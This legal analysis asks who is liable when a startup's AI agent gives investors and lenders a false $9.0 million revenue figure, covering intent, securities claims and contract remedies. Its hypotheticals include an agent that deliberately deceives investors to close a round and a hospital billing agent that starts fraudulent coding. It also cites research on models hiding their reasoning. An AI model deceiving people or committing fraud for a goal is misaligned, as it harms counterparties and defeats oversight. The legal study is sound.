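McKeown's opinion could help investors who want a court to go further. She treated imputation under Rule 10b-5 as a question of federal securities law, guided by agency principles, so the Restatement's definition of an agent doesn't strictly bind a federal court. Her policy reasons also fit software well, because the startup chose the AI agent, controlled how closely anyone watched it, and gained from its work, while the funds could do none of these things.

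But McKeown's reasons concern who should pay for a fraud that someone committed. They don't establish that there was a fraud. The Supreme Court refused in *Hochfelder* to extend the rule to careless auditors, even though doing so might have helped investors. The Fifth Circuit likewise said that the state of mind must "actually exist" in someone who made the misrepresentation or caused it. A trial judge following these cases would probably reject the claim in case D, though that claim offers the strongest argument for changing the law.

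### Can software's behavior amount to intent?

Some researchers argue that intent doesn't require inner experience. Courts already infer what people intended largely from what they did and knew, and a precise enough definition could apply to software too.

*Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (Ashton, 2022) bases its definitions on English and American criminal law. Under these definitions, a program directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action would cause the result, and aimed at that result. The paper also covers results that a program brings about as a means to something else, and side effects that it foresees as almost certain.

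On Ashton's definition, an agent intends the means it uses to reach its goal, and this is the part that matters most for a fundraising agent. The startup's AI agent has the goal of closing the round, and deceiving the funds is useful to it only for that purpose. If it sends the $9.0 million figure so that the funds will believe it and invest, their false belief is a means to closing the round, so the agent intends it. Case D's log supports that account, while Case C's log is equally consistent with an arithmetic mistake.

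Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to tell the two apart without relying on a confession. They compare what the program did with an alternative, and suppose that the outcome in question will happen whichever it chooses. If the alternative would then serve the program's goal at least as well, the program acted as it did in order to bring the outcome about. In simplified form, a program that chose action *a* over *b* intended outcome *X* if

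E[U | *a*] ≤ E[U | *b*, with *X* guaranteed],

where U measures how well the program achieves its goal and E is the average that the program expects.

Suppose the AI agent scores one point for each fund that invests. It expects 40 percent of funds to invest if they believe ARR is $9.0 million and 25 percent if they believe the true figure, $6.0 million. It therefore expects to earn an average of 0.40 points per fund by sending the false figure and 0.25 by sending the true one. If the funds were going to believe $9.0 million whatever the agent wrote, sending the true figure would also earn 0.40. The false figure would then have no advantage, which means the agent chose it to create the belief.

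The result is different if the agent multiplies the best month by 12 because a template requires it, and the agent is scored on following the template. That agent would send the higher figure even if the funds were certain to believe it anyway, so it did not intend to create that belief. A language model has no visible score of this kind, but the researchers show that its intentions can be inferred from its behavior. An investigator could tell the startup's agent that a fund already believes the higher figure and see whether the agent still sends that figure.

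Deception also requires that the speaker not believe the statement. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and other colleagues define belief by how a program acts. If the startup's AI agent used $6.0 million when it forecast the company's cash but $9.0 million when it wrote to investors, it acted as if the lower figure were true. If it used $9.0 million for both, it was probably just mistaken.

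These definitions identify a program's intent but don't connect it to the company. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, tries to do that in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that if a man with memory loss constantly consults a notebook, the notebook is in effect part of his memory. Diamantis argues that a company's software can likewise be part of its mind if the company relies on it closely enough to remember things and make decisions. He concludes that the law should sometimes treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

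On this view, the startup in case D would have scienter. Its accounting system held the true figure, and its AI agent chose the false one to help close the round. The intent would belong to the company, which is already a legal person, so investors would not need to show that software is one. A company can now reduce its exposure to fraud claims by giving an employee's job to a machine, and Diamantis's approach would also remove that odd incentive.

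Case C would remain doubtful. The startup would "know" that ARR was $6.0 million, but investors would still need evidence that the agent sent the wrong figure in order to mislead them.

The main legal objection to counting a company's computers as part of its mind is that this could turn ordinary errors into knowing falsehoods. Nearly every company that misstates its revenue has the right number on a server. Posner rejected a rule that would give a corporation "a state of mind that none of its employees had", and his example of the innocent clerk would have a different result if the computers counted. Diamantis can answer that knowledge is only half of scienter, and that the clerk had no intent to deceive. That answer works for intentional fraud but less well for recklessness, since a company that "knew" the truth and published something else would look reckless almost by definition.

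A second objection is that fraud is a serious accusation because it condemns a person's choice to deceive, and a functional definition of intent leaves out whatever makes that choice blameworthy. This objection is stronger against punishing a company than against making it repay its investors. Liability for damages has long been separate from blame, since an innocent founder already bears the cost when a human employee lies within the scope of the job.

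Functional definitions of intent may also be too broad. A program that tests thousands of email subject lines and keeps those that bring the most replies will come to favor misleading ones if they work better. It could meet a loose definition of intent without anything like a plan. Ashton's requirement that the program foresee the result would exclude some simple systems, but courts would need expert evidence to apply it, and the experts would disagree.

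The most practical objection is that an AI agent's written reasoning may not show what drove its output. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent.

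So the lack of a stated motive in case C's log is weak evidence that the agent had none. The line in case D's log is better evidence of a motive, but not conclusive, because the agent might have sent the same figure without it. A company could also easily avoid a rule that made liability depend on such lines, by choosing a model that writes less or by keeping only summaries of its reasoning. Testing how the agent behaves, as Ward and colleagues propose, is harder to evade.

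### What an AI agent's log could prove in court

Even if a log cannot establish the AI agent's own intent, it may be the investors' best evidence of what people knew or intended. If the founder had told the agent to "always give the highest revenue number we can defend", a jury could infer something about the founder's intent from that instruction. Records of who opened the log, and when, could show that the founder had seen the false figure. If the founder dismissed alerts, an apparent case C could turn out to be case B.

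The log would also show which funds received the figure, what the agent had fetched before writing the message, and whether anyone edited it. A complete log showing regular reviews and no earlier errors would help the company, because it would be strong evidence that its founder was careful.

Getting such a record into evidence is probably not the investors' main difficulty. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence limit hearsay to statements made by a person, so courts have generally held that output a machine produces by itself is not hearsay, though they have rarely had to apply this to a language model's prose. The investors would also have to show that the record is authentic, for instance with testimony about how the system stores it.

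Investors in case D can get the line about closing the round past the hearsay rule by arguing that no person said it, but that makes it hard to present the line as anyone's confession. They could argue instead that the line is the company's own statement, which the rules also allow. The startup would reply that a company's statement about its motives proves little when nobody in the company had those motives or knew the statement existed.

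An expert could run the agent again to test whether the instruction to close the round makes it more likely to give the false figure. Suppose the expert repeats the funds' question 200 times with the instruction and 200 times without it. If the agent gives the false figure 60 times with the instruction and 10 times without it, the instruction clearly contributes to the error. That would be useful evidence about the system, though it could not show why the agent sent this particular message. The test also requires the same model, instructions and data, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time of trial.

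If a log is missing, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow a judge to tell the jury to presume it was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would not normally show that intent, but deleting the log after a fund complained might.

### Criminal charges need a guilty employee

A corporation can commit a crime under US law, but prosecutors normally have to trace its guilt to an employee who acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Peterson and Nolette (Mondaq, 2025) quote a federal appeals court's statement that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and argue that AI agents will make this requirement hard to meet.

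Their main example is a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government. The hospital tells it to maximize receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent decides that the hospital needs more money and starts assigning false billing codes. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". At worst, the hospital's staff were negligent in not noticing, and punishing them for a crime they neither committed nor knew about would raise constitutional problems.

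Prosecuting the hospital itself would also be difficult. Peterson and Nolette doubt that an AI agent has intent in the criminal law's sense. They argue that even if it did, nobody could establish what it intended, because its decision-making is mostly opaque. This second point seems too strong, since logs and repeated tests can reveal a good deal about why an agent behaves as it does, even if they rarely prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The more serious obstacle is that no employee is guilty, and better evidence about the software would not change that.

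When no single employee knew enough, prosecutors have sometimes tried to prove a company's knowledge by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Without this rule, a company could avoid knowledge by dividing a task among many people.

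The federal appeals court in Washington was much less receptive in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court set aside the verdict under the False Claims Act, a civil fraud statute, because the jury instructions let jurors combine facts known to different innocent employees to find that the company knew its claims were false.

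Suppose that in case C the bookkeeper knows ARR is $6.0 million, while an assistant who schedules calls has seen the agent quote $9.0 million. Neither has compared the two numbers. Under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, the startup knew that the $9.0 million figure was false, but under *Science Applications* it did not.

This disagreement matters less for fraud than it first appears. *Bank of New England* concerned a duty to report transactions, and the instruction combined knowledge of facts. Fraud also requires an intent to deceive, which neither the bookkeeper nor the assistant had. In a 1990 criminal case involving LBS Bank, which the Fifth Circuit quoted in *Southland*, a trial court accepted that a company could have the collective knowledge of its employees but held that it could not have their collective intent. Combining the AI agent's log with what the employees knew would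 not help prosecutors either, unless a court first accepted that software can have knowledge or intent.

Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes instead, since many of these require a less culpable state of mind and some allow double or triple damages. They think juries' ideas of knowing and willful conduct will eventually adapt to AI agents. For a false revenue figure, a civil case under Rule 10b-5 would still require scienter, so it would fail in case C for much the same reason as a prosecution. The government would need a provision that punishes negligence or one that requires no fault.

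## Which investor claims need no proof of intent?

Investors who cannot prove scienter may still recover under laws that punish carelessness or impose liability without any fault. Two of the main federal provisions apply only to public offerings, so they do little for the funds in the example. The funds' best claim in case C is probably under a state securities act, because the startup would have to prove that it took reasonable care. They may have an even simpler claim if the AI agent's outreach broke the rules on registration. (Contract law adds others, such as breach of a warranty in the purchase agreement.)

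### Statements in a public offering

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) covers material misstatements and omissions in the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before a public offering. Anyone who acquired the registered shares can sue. They don't have to prove intent or carelessness, and they usually don't have to prove reliance.

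The company has almost no defense. It can show that the buyer knew the statement was false or that something else caused the loss, but proving that it was careful does not help. Its directors, the officers who signed the document and the underwriters can also be liable, but they have a due-diligence defense if they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. This defense is easier to prove for material that an outside expert, such as an auditor, has certified. Auditors do not normally certify ARR, so directors would usually need to show that they had investigated that figure themselves.

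Buyers recover the price they paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares were worth when they sued or sold. Section 11 doesn't help the funds, because the startup never filed a registration statement. But if the startup later went public and its AI agent put the $9.0 million figure into that statement, the startup would be liable even if its founder had been as careful as in case C. Section 11 would still not cover an answer the agent gave in a chat.

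Section 12(a)(2) looks like a better fit for chats and emails. It appears in the U.S. Code under *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications* and covers false statements made "by means of a prospectus or oral communication". A buyer must show that the statement was materially false and that they did not know it was. To avoid liability, the seller must then prove that it did not know either, and could not have known with reasonable care. The Act's definition of a prospectus includes any letter or written "communication" that offers a security for sale, which seems to include an email from an AI agent making such an offer.

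The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Gustafson v. Alloyd Co.* (1995). In 1989 the owners of Alloyd sold nearly all of its stock for about $20.8 million. The price included $2.1 million for an estimated increase in the company's net worth. An audit found that earnings had been lower than estimated, and the contract entitled the buyers to $815,000 back. The sellers paid it with interest, but the buyers sued to undo the whole sale.

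The Court held, five to four, that a prospectus is a document that offers securities to the public, so a private sale contract is not one. Justice Kennedy wrote that people who communicate casually can hardly avoid leaving out some fact that would qualify what they say. If every such omission created liability, buyers would in effect have "an option to rescind".

His concern applies to an AI agent, which may answer thousands of questions without a lawyer reading any of the answers. But the agent's company has a written record of every answer and can correct mistakes before closing. This difference probably would not persuade a court to let the funds sue, because *Gustafson* depends on whether the offering was public, not on how easily the seller could have checked its statements.

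### What the SEC can do about carelessness

Section 17(a) of the same Act prohibits fraud in the offer or sale of securities, including private sales. In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the case about the supervisor who did not stop his salespeople's false claims, the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under paragraph (1), which covers schemes to defraud, but not under the other two paragraphs. Paragraph (2) prohibits obtaining money or property through a materially untrue statement or misleading omission, and paragraph (3) prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer.

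The Court reasoned that "device", "scheme" and "artifice" in paragraph (1) all describe deliberate conduct, whereas paragraph (3) is about the effect on buyers. The SEC argued that none of the paragraphs required scienter, because Congress had dropped "willfully" from an early draft. The Court found that history too ambiguous to change the meaning of paragraph (1). Lower courts have since treated negligence as enough for paragraphs (2) and (3).

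The startup obtained $20 million with the help of a false figure, so the main dispute under paragraph (2) would be whether it was careless. In case B it almost certainly was. In case C the SEC would have to show that the startup was careless even though its founder had tested and supervised the agent carefully, perhaps because nobody compared the agent's revenue figures with the books before closing. Most lower courts have held that *Janus* does not limit paragraph (2), which doesn't use the word "make".

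The funds cannot bring this claim themselves. The Supreme Court left open whether private investors can sue under section 17(a), and federal appeals courts have since almost uniformly held that they cannot. The SEC decides whether to bring the case, and it may pass on to the funds any money it recovers. A careful founder might avoid a court order against future violations, because under *Aaron* the degree of past intentional wrongdoing is an important factor in granting one.

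### State securities acts

Many states have adopted a version of the Uniform Securities Act, a model law last rewritten in 2002. Section 509 of that act closely resembles section 12(a)(2) but does not mention a prospectus, so it covers private sales. The buyer must show that the seller made the sale by means of a materially false or misleading statement and that the buyer did not know the truth. In most states the buyer doesn't have to prove reliance.

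The seller must then prove that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have known even with reasonable care. If it fails, the buyer can return the shares and recover the price with interest, minus any income from the shares, plus legal costs and reasonable attorneys' fees. Buyers must sue within two years of discovering the facts and within five years of the violation.

The startup's defense in case C is weaker than the founder's careful work suggests. The company is the seller, and it had the true figure in its accounts and the false one in its agent's log. The funds would argue that anyone could have compared the two in a few minutes before the company accepted $20 million. The startup would reply that its agent had given hundreds of answers, that the founder had checked a sensible sample of them, and that the act requires reasonable care rather than perfection. For a minor detail,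 that should be enough. For the figure that determined the price, a court could well expect a company to check what its agent had told the buyers. (What reasonable care requires in practice depends on the standards of supervision that apply to AI agents.)

The burden of proof also matters when the evidence is poor. Suppose the startup kept no record of the founder's tests and routinely deleted the agent's log after 30 days. The missing records would hurt the funds in a negligence claim, because they have to prove the startup was careless, but would hurt the startup under section 509, because it has to prove it was not.

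The founder could be personally liable too. Section 509 covers executive officers, directors and people who control the seller, unless they prove that they did not know of the conduct behind the claim and could not have known even with reasonable care. In case C, the founder's defense might succeed even if the company's failed, because the founder did not keep the accounts and had no warning about the agent.

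State laws vary. California lets a seller escape liability by proving reasonable care. New York's highest court interpreted the Martin Act in 1926 to let the state attorney general act without proving scienter, which *Aaron* mentions in a footnote. The Act gives private investors no right to sue. Federal law prevents states from requiring registration of a valid Rule 506 offering, but courts have generally let investors bring state claims for misstatements in such offerings.

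### Negligent misrepresentation

Investors can also sue for negligent misrepresentation, the claim that Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts describes the version that many US courts follow. It applies to people who supply false information for others to use in business, including when the supplier has a financial interest in the transaction.

This claim is harder to win than one under section 509, because the funds, like Moffatt, would have to prove carelessness and reasonable reliance. Some states add limits. New York, for example, requires a special relationship between the parties, which an ordinary negotiation between a startup and a venture fund may not create.

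Purchase agreements often state that the buyer relied only on the representations in the contract, which can defeat a claim based on an AI agent's earlier email. Such a clause is less useful against claims under the securities acts, because Section 14 of the Securities Act voids any provision that requires a buyer to waive compliance with the Act, and the Uniform Securities Act has a similar rule.

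### When outreach costs the company its exemption

Section 12(a)(1) lets buyers return securities and recover the price with interest if the company sold them without either registering the offering or qualifying for an exemption. Buyers do not have to show that anyone said anything false, and the company cannot defend itself by proving that it was careful. The funds in case C could therefore get all their money back, though their claim would not depend on the revenue figure.

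Suppose the startup relied on Rule 506(b), which prohibits general solicitation. The SEC says in *Private Placements* that public advertising and general solicitation are incompatible with the exemption behind that rule. It also warns that offering securities to even one person who does not meet the conditions can put the whole offering in violation.

No fixed number of emails amounts to general solicitation. A company can avoid it by approaching only investors with whom it has a "pre-existing, substantive relationship", which means, roughly, that it already knew enough about them to judge their finances and experience. The law firm McGuireWoods (2015) notes that this is not the only way. SEC staff have also accepted introductions through informal networks of experienced investors. But Wiggin and Dana's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on General Solicitations* quotes the staff's warning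 that the risk increases with the number of people contacted who lack financial experience or any earlier relationship with the company.

An AI agent makes it easy to cross this line, because contacting one more investor takes almost no extra work. A founder might write to 40 funds that friends had recommended, while an agent with a contact list could write to 4,000. If all 4,000 were professional venture funds, the startup could argue that it had not solicited the general public, but it would have no earlier relationship with most of them.

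A public chat page is even riskier. Companies may publish factual business information if they do not present it as an offer of securities, but McGuireWoods explains that such information generally excludes forecasts and opinions about a security's value. If a startup copied Lyzr's investor page, including the year-end revenue projection, and made it public, it could not rely on that guidance.

Software could also help a company comply. *General Solicitation and General Advertising* (2021), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes cases in which SEC staff accepted a 30-day waiting period, a vetting process or a long questionnaire as evidence that a relationship existed before the offer. The waiting period was for private investment funds, which often raise money continuously, so SEC staff might not accept it from a startup raising a single round. But the startup's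 agent could vet each investor before mentioning the round, and its log would record the order of events.

If the agent did solicit generally, a fund that had known the founder for years could probably rescind, as could the strangers who invested. The company has to prove that its offering qualified for an exemption, and the SEC's rules treat general solicitation as a significant failure for the whole offering.

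The startup could have avoided the problem by using Rule 506(c) and verifying that every buyer was accredited. In March 2025, SEC staff confirmed that when the minimum investment is high, verification may require little more than checking that nobody else is financing the purchase. Congress has provided that general solicitation does not by itself make a Rule 506 offering public, so a properly run Rule 506(c) sale should also stay outside section 12(a)(2).

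Buyers must also sue under section 12(a)(1) within one year of the violation, regardless of when they discover it. A fund that first learns the true revenue from accounts it receives 14 months after closing would be too late, although it could still sue under section 509 for the false statement.

New rules could leave even fewer startups exposed to these claims. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to simplify exempt offerings with a target date of October 2026, but calls the agenda's dates "aspirational". Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* mentions looser limits on solicitation under Rule 506(b) as one possibility. On September 30, the SEC (2026) asked for comment on letting individuals qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding certain professional credentials. That would let an AI agent solicit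 more people under Rule 506(c), many of whom would have fewer resources than a venture fund to check its answers.

Section 12(a)(1) is therefore an unreliable remedy for false statements. A startup could have to return everyone's money if its agent contacted 4,000 strangers, even if everything the agent told them was true. If the agent instead misled a few old contacts, the startup would owe nothing under this provision.

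### Which claims are open in case C?

| Claim | Who may sue | What they must show | Main defense | Recovery | Open in case C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Buyers of registered shares | False registration statement | None based on care for the company; due diligence for others | Price minus value | No, nothing was registered |
| Section 12(a)(1) | Buyers | Sale with neither registration nor an exemption | The offering was exempt | Price plus interest, for the shares | Only if the exemption failed |
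| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers in a public offering | False prospectus or related oral statement | Reasonable care | Price plus interest, for the shares, minus losses from other causes | Probably not, the sale was private |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC only | Negligence, and money obtained by a false statement or a practice that operates as a fraud | The company was careful | Penalties, repayment, court orders | Doubtful |
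| State acts based on section 509 | Buyers | Sale by means of a false statement | Reasonable care, which the seller must prove | Price plus interest and legal fees, for the shares | Yes, and the startup must prove care |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Investors who relied on the statement | Carelessness, justified reliance and loss | The company was careful, or reliance was unjustified | Overpayment and related losses | Doubtful |

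The answers are the same in case D because none of these claims depends on why the AI agent gave the false figure. In case B, the founder's failure to act on warnings would make the negligence claims much stronger and the reasonable-care defense very hard to prove.

### What would the funds get back?

The funds paid $20 million for a stake worth about $13.3 million, and the multiple of ten that they used makes no difference to this overpayment. At 15 times ARR, the company would be valued at $135 million on the false figure and $90 million on the true one. The funds would own 14.8 percent instead of 22.2 percent, but their stake would still be worth $13.3 million:

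overpayment = $20 million × (1 − 6.0 / 9.0) ≈ $6.7 million.

A court would normally award about $6.7 million for negligent misrepresentation. Rescission returns the full $20 million, but the funds have to give back their shares. If the shares are still worth $13.3 million, the funds gain the same $6.7 million, plus interest.

The two remedies have different results when the shares change in value. If demand for the startup's product collapsed and the stake fell to $4 million, rescission would leave the funds $16 million better off than keeping the shares, because the startup would also bear the loss that the false figure did not cause. If the stake had instead risen to $30 million, no fund would want to rescind. Justice Kennedy was worried about buyers having this option to rescind.

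Section 12(a)(2) removes most of this advantage. If the startup proved that the collapse in demand caused $9.3 million of the loss, the court would deduct that amount. The funds would receive $10.7 million for shares worth $4 million, again a gain of $6.7 million. The U.S. Code applies this deduction to section 12(a)(2) but not to 12(a)(1), and section 509 of the Uniform Securities Act has no equivalent.

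These calculations assume that the company's whole value rises and falls with ARR, but the $20 million in new cash is worth the same whatever the revenue is. If the funds had applied the multiple of ten only to the existing business, they would have bought 18.2 percent of a company they thought was worth $110 million but was actually worth $80 million. Their stake would have been worth $14.5 million, which is $5.5 million less than they paid. The calculations also leave out the special rights venture investors usually receive, such as being repaid before the founder if the company is sold. And they assume that the funds would have invested at a lower price, though some might have declined to invest.

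The most important assumption is that the startup can pay. Rescission is most valuable after a company has failed, but by then it may have spent the $20 million. In bankruptcy, investors who want to rescind a share purchase rank behind the company's ordinary creditors, so they may receive nothing.

The funds would then turn to the founder. In *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a "seller" under what is now section 12(a)(1) includes anyone who successfully solicits a purchase at least partly for their own financial benefit or that of the security's owner. A founder who left all the correspondence to an AI agent could deny soliciting anyone, but a founder who joined the final calls would have difficulty denying it. If the offering had lost its exemption, that second founder could owe the funds their $20 million even in case C, and careful supervision of the agent would be no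 defense.

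## What can lenders, suppliers and other counterparties claim?

Lenders and suppliers normally can't use the securities laws, so they rely on contract and tort law. In case C, this can leave them better off than an investor suing under Rule 10b-5. They can usually undo a contract if a material false statement led them to sign it, and they can claim damages if the contract itself guaranteed the false figure. Neither remedy depends on what anyone at the startup knew. The funds also have both remedies under their purchase agreement. But the wording of a contract can remove the right to undo it and narrow the claim for damages.

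### Contracts that nobody read

When a company's AI agent orders supplies, the orders bind the company even if no person there sees them. Under section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted this model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act's drafters reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. They had in mind systems with preset limits, such as an automaker's computer that orders parts automatically. But they also thought software might one day learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the act accordingly.

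The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which also applies in New York. The rule, set out in the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010), adds the condition that the program's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A company's own AI agent will normally meet this condition, because the uniform act was drafted on the view that such a program is the tool of whoever uses it. The condition matters more when an outsider has taken control of the agent.

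The uniform act treats people's mistakes more generously than software's. Suppose a customer orders from a company's AI agent and types 1,000 instead of 100. Under section 10, the customer can cancel if the agent offered no chance to catch the error, such as a confirmation screen. The customer must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have received no benefit from them.

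If the AI agent makes the same mistake, its company has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that did not accept the risk of a serious mistake can get out of the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A supplier might well have reason to question an order for 1,000 laptops from a company with three employees, but not an order for 1,000 pens.

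### Undoing the contract or claiming damages

These statutes make the contract binding, but ordinary contract law still decides what happens if a false statement induced it. In *ABRY Partners V v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), the Delaware Court of Chancery cited a leading treatise for the rule that a misled party traditionally must show that the statement was both fraudulent and material to win damages for deceit, but need show only one of the two to undo the contract.

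A misled party can rescind a contract over an innocent falsehood if it concerned something important and the party was justified in relying on it. Under the Restatement, mere carelessness in failing to check the statement usually does not prevent rescission. Rescission is less useful to a supplier whose goods the startup has already used, and it does not compensate anyone for lost profit.

To recover damages outside the contract, a counterparty must prove fault. It can sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Jake Moffatt did, or for fraud. Common-law fraud in Delaware covers false statements made with "reckless indifference to the truth", so a fraud claim might succeed in case B but should fail in case C.

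English law is harder on the company. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the company owes damages for a false statement that induced the contract unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made. In case C, careful testing might give the startup reasonable grounds. But the founder never saw the $9.0 million figure, so the startup may struggle to show that anyone believed it.

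A simpler claim is for breach of warranty, which is a promise in the contract that a fact is true. If the fact is false, the company must pay, however careful the company was. The other side may not have to believe the fact. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), New York's highest court let CBS sue over a warranty about the profits of magazines it had bought, although CBS had doubted the figures before the deal closed.

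### When the counterparty promises that it did not rely

*ABRY* is the leading Delaware case on non-reliance clauses, in which one side confirms that it relied only on the statements in the contract. ABRY, a private equity firm, bought a publisher from Providence, another private equity firm, for $500 million. ABRY alleged that the publisher's accounts were false and sought to undo the sale. But it had agreed to a non-reliance clause and to a $20 million cap on claims about statements in the contract.

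Strine largely upheld both. A party that clearly promises not to rely on statements made outside the contract cannot later sue over them, as JD Supra's *When Not to Rely* explains. Mondaq's *Ruling in ABRY Partners v. Providence Equity Case Has Lessons* reports that the cap would also hold unless Providence had lied or had known that the publisher's statements in the contract were false; recklessness was not enough.

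The decision matters for AI agents because almost everything they tell a counterparty is outside the contract. A good non-reliance clause could defeat a claim over the agent's emails in all four cases, even case A. If someone copied the false figure into the contract, a cap like Providence's would still protect the startup in case B, because the founder was reckless but did not know the figure was false. So state of mind can decide a claim that would otherwise not depend on it.

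A recent Delaware Court of Chancery decision, *Feeney Brothers Excavation Trust v. Artera Services Holdco, LLC* (2026), shows how much a counterparty can lose this way. Two brothers sold their construction business partly for shares in the buyer's parent company. They alleged that executives had told them in a slideshow that an independent consultant valued the shares at $160 each and that 2021 earnings would be $430 million. Earnings were actually $312 million, and by 2024 the shares were worth $0.08. At that price, the 187,500 shares the brothers' family trusts had received, supposedly worth $30 million, would be worth $15,000.

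The court dismissed the case in July 2026. The sellers had confirmed in writing that there were no representations outside a particular part of the contract, so they could not sue over the slideshow. The contract mentioned the $160 value only in its opening definitions, which created no obligation. A counterparty that cares about a number from an AI agent should therefore have it written into the contract as a warranty.

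### Notices that an AI may make mistakes

A company might instead warn users, beside its agent's answers, that AI can make mistakes. Such a notice is much weaker than a non-reliance clause because it comes only from the company. In *FdG Logistics v. A&R Logistics* (2016), the Delaware court required the misled party itself to state unambiguously that it had not relied on statements outside the contract, according to Pillsbury's *Anti-Reliance Disclaimers in Delaware*.

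The company could still argue that the notice made it less reasonable to rely on the agent's answer. That argument is fair if the agent guessed at a delivery date, but weak if the company presented the agent as its source of financial information and the agent gave an exact revenue figure. A general notice also does not cancel a written warranty. In *Agentic AI, Corporate Communication, and Market Integrity*, Bauer and Langenbucher (2026) argue that regulators should expect listed companies to have enforceable technical limits on their agents rather than rely on disclaimers.

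### A loan based on the false figure

Suppose the startup's AI agent gives the same $9.0 million ARR figure to a lender that offers companies loans of half their ARR. The lender advances $4.5 million, but would have advanced only $3.0 million on the true figure. The startup warrants in the loan agreement that its accounts are accurate.

This warranty does not help the lender, because the accounts *are* accurate. They support ARR of $6.0 million, and it was the agent that misstated it. ARR is not a standard accounting measure either, so the accounts may not mention it. Whether the lender has a warranty claim in case C depends on what else the startup promised:

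| What the startup warrants | Breached in case C? |
|---|---|
| The accounts are accurate | No |
| ARR is $9.0 million | Yes |
| All written information given to the lender is accurate in all material respects | Yes |
| The same, but only "to the startup's knowledge" | Probably not, if this means what its officers actually knew |

A breach of warranty normally allows a lender to demand the whole $4.5 million at once. This helps most if the lender discovers the error while the startup still has cash. If the agreement warrants only the accounts, the lender can try to rescind the loan instead, which would also mean early repayment. But if the lender has also signed a non-reliance clause, it may have to wait for the startup to repay on schedule.

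Suppose the lender discovers the false figure only after the startup has failed, and recovers $2.0 million, losing $2.5 million. If it had lent $3.0 million and recovered the same amount, it would have lost $1.0 million, so the false figure cost it $1.5 million. Suing the startup for that sum would achieve little, because the startup already owes the unpaid loan and cannot pay it. The lender would need to sue someone else, most obviously the founder. In case C the founder was neither dishonest nor careless, so the lender would probably recover nothing more unless the founder had personally guaranteed the loan.

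### False statements to banks

If the lender is a federally insured bank, a false revenue figure can also lead to criminal charges. Under Section 1014 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to influence such a bank's decision on a loan can face up to 30 years in prison. A separate statute covers schemes to defraud a bank.

The founder in case A could be guilty under section 1014 even if the AI agent sent the message, because federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes someone or something else to carry out the criminal act. Case B is harder to prosecute than to sue over, because the crime requires knowledge, and recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors would have to show willful blindness, meaning the founder believed the figure was probably false and deliberately avoided finding out. The founder committed no crime in case C or D.

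Half-truths can fall outside section 1014. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a borrower mentioned borrowing $110,000 from a bank when the total was $219,000. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute covers false statements but not misleading ones that are true. An AI agent that told a bank "our March revenue annualizes to $9.0 million" might have made no false statement under section 1014. A founder who planned the message to deceive the bank could still face a bank fraud charge.

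### Whose knowledge counts when programs make the deal?

Sometimes a program accepts terms that its owner would never have agreed to, even though nobody made a false statement. Courts then have to decide whether the other side knew of the mistake. The best-known judgment on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing offers to trade there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. With few offers left, the exchange's software classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay and bought ether for them at the best available price.

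The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when market data ran out. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

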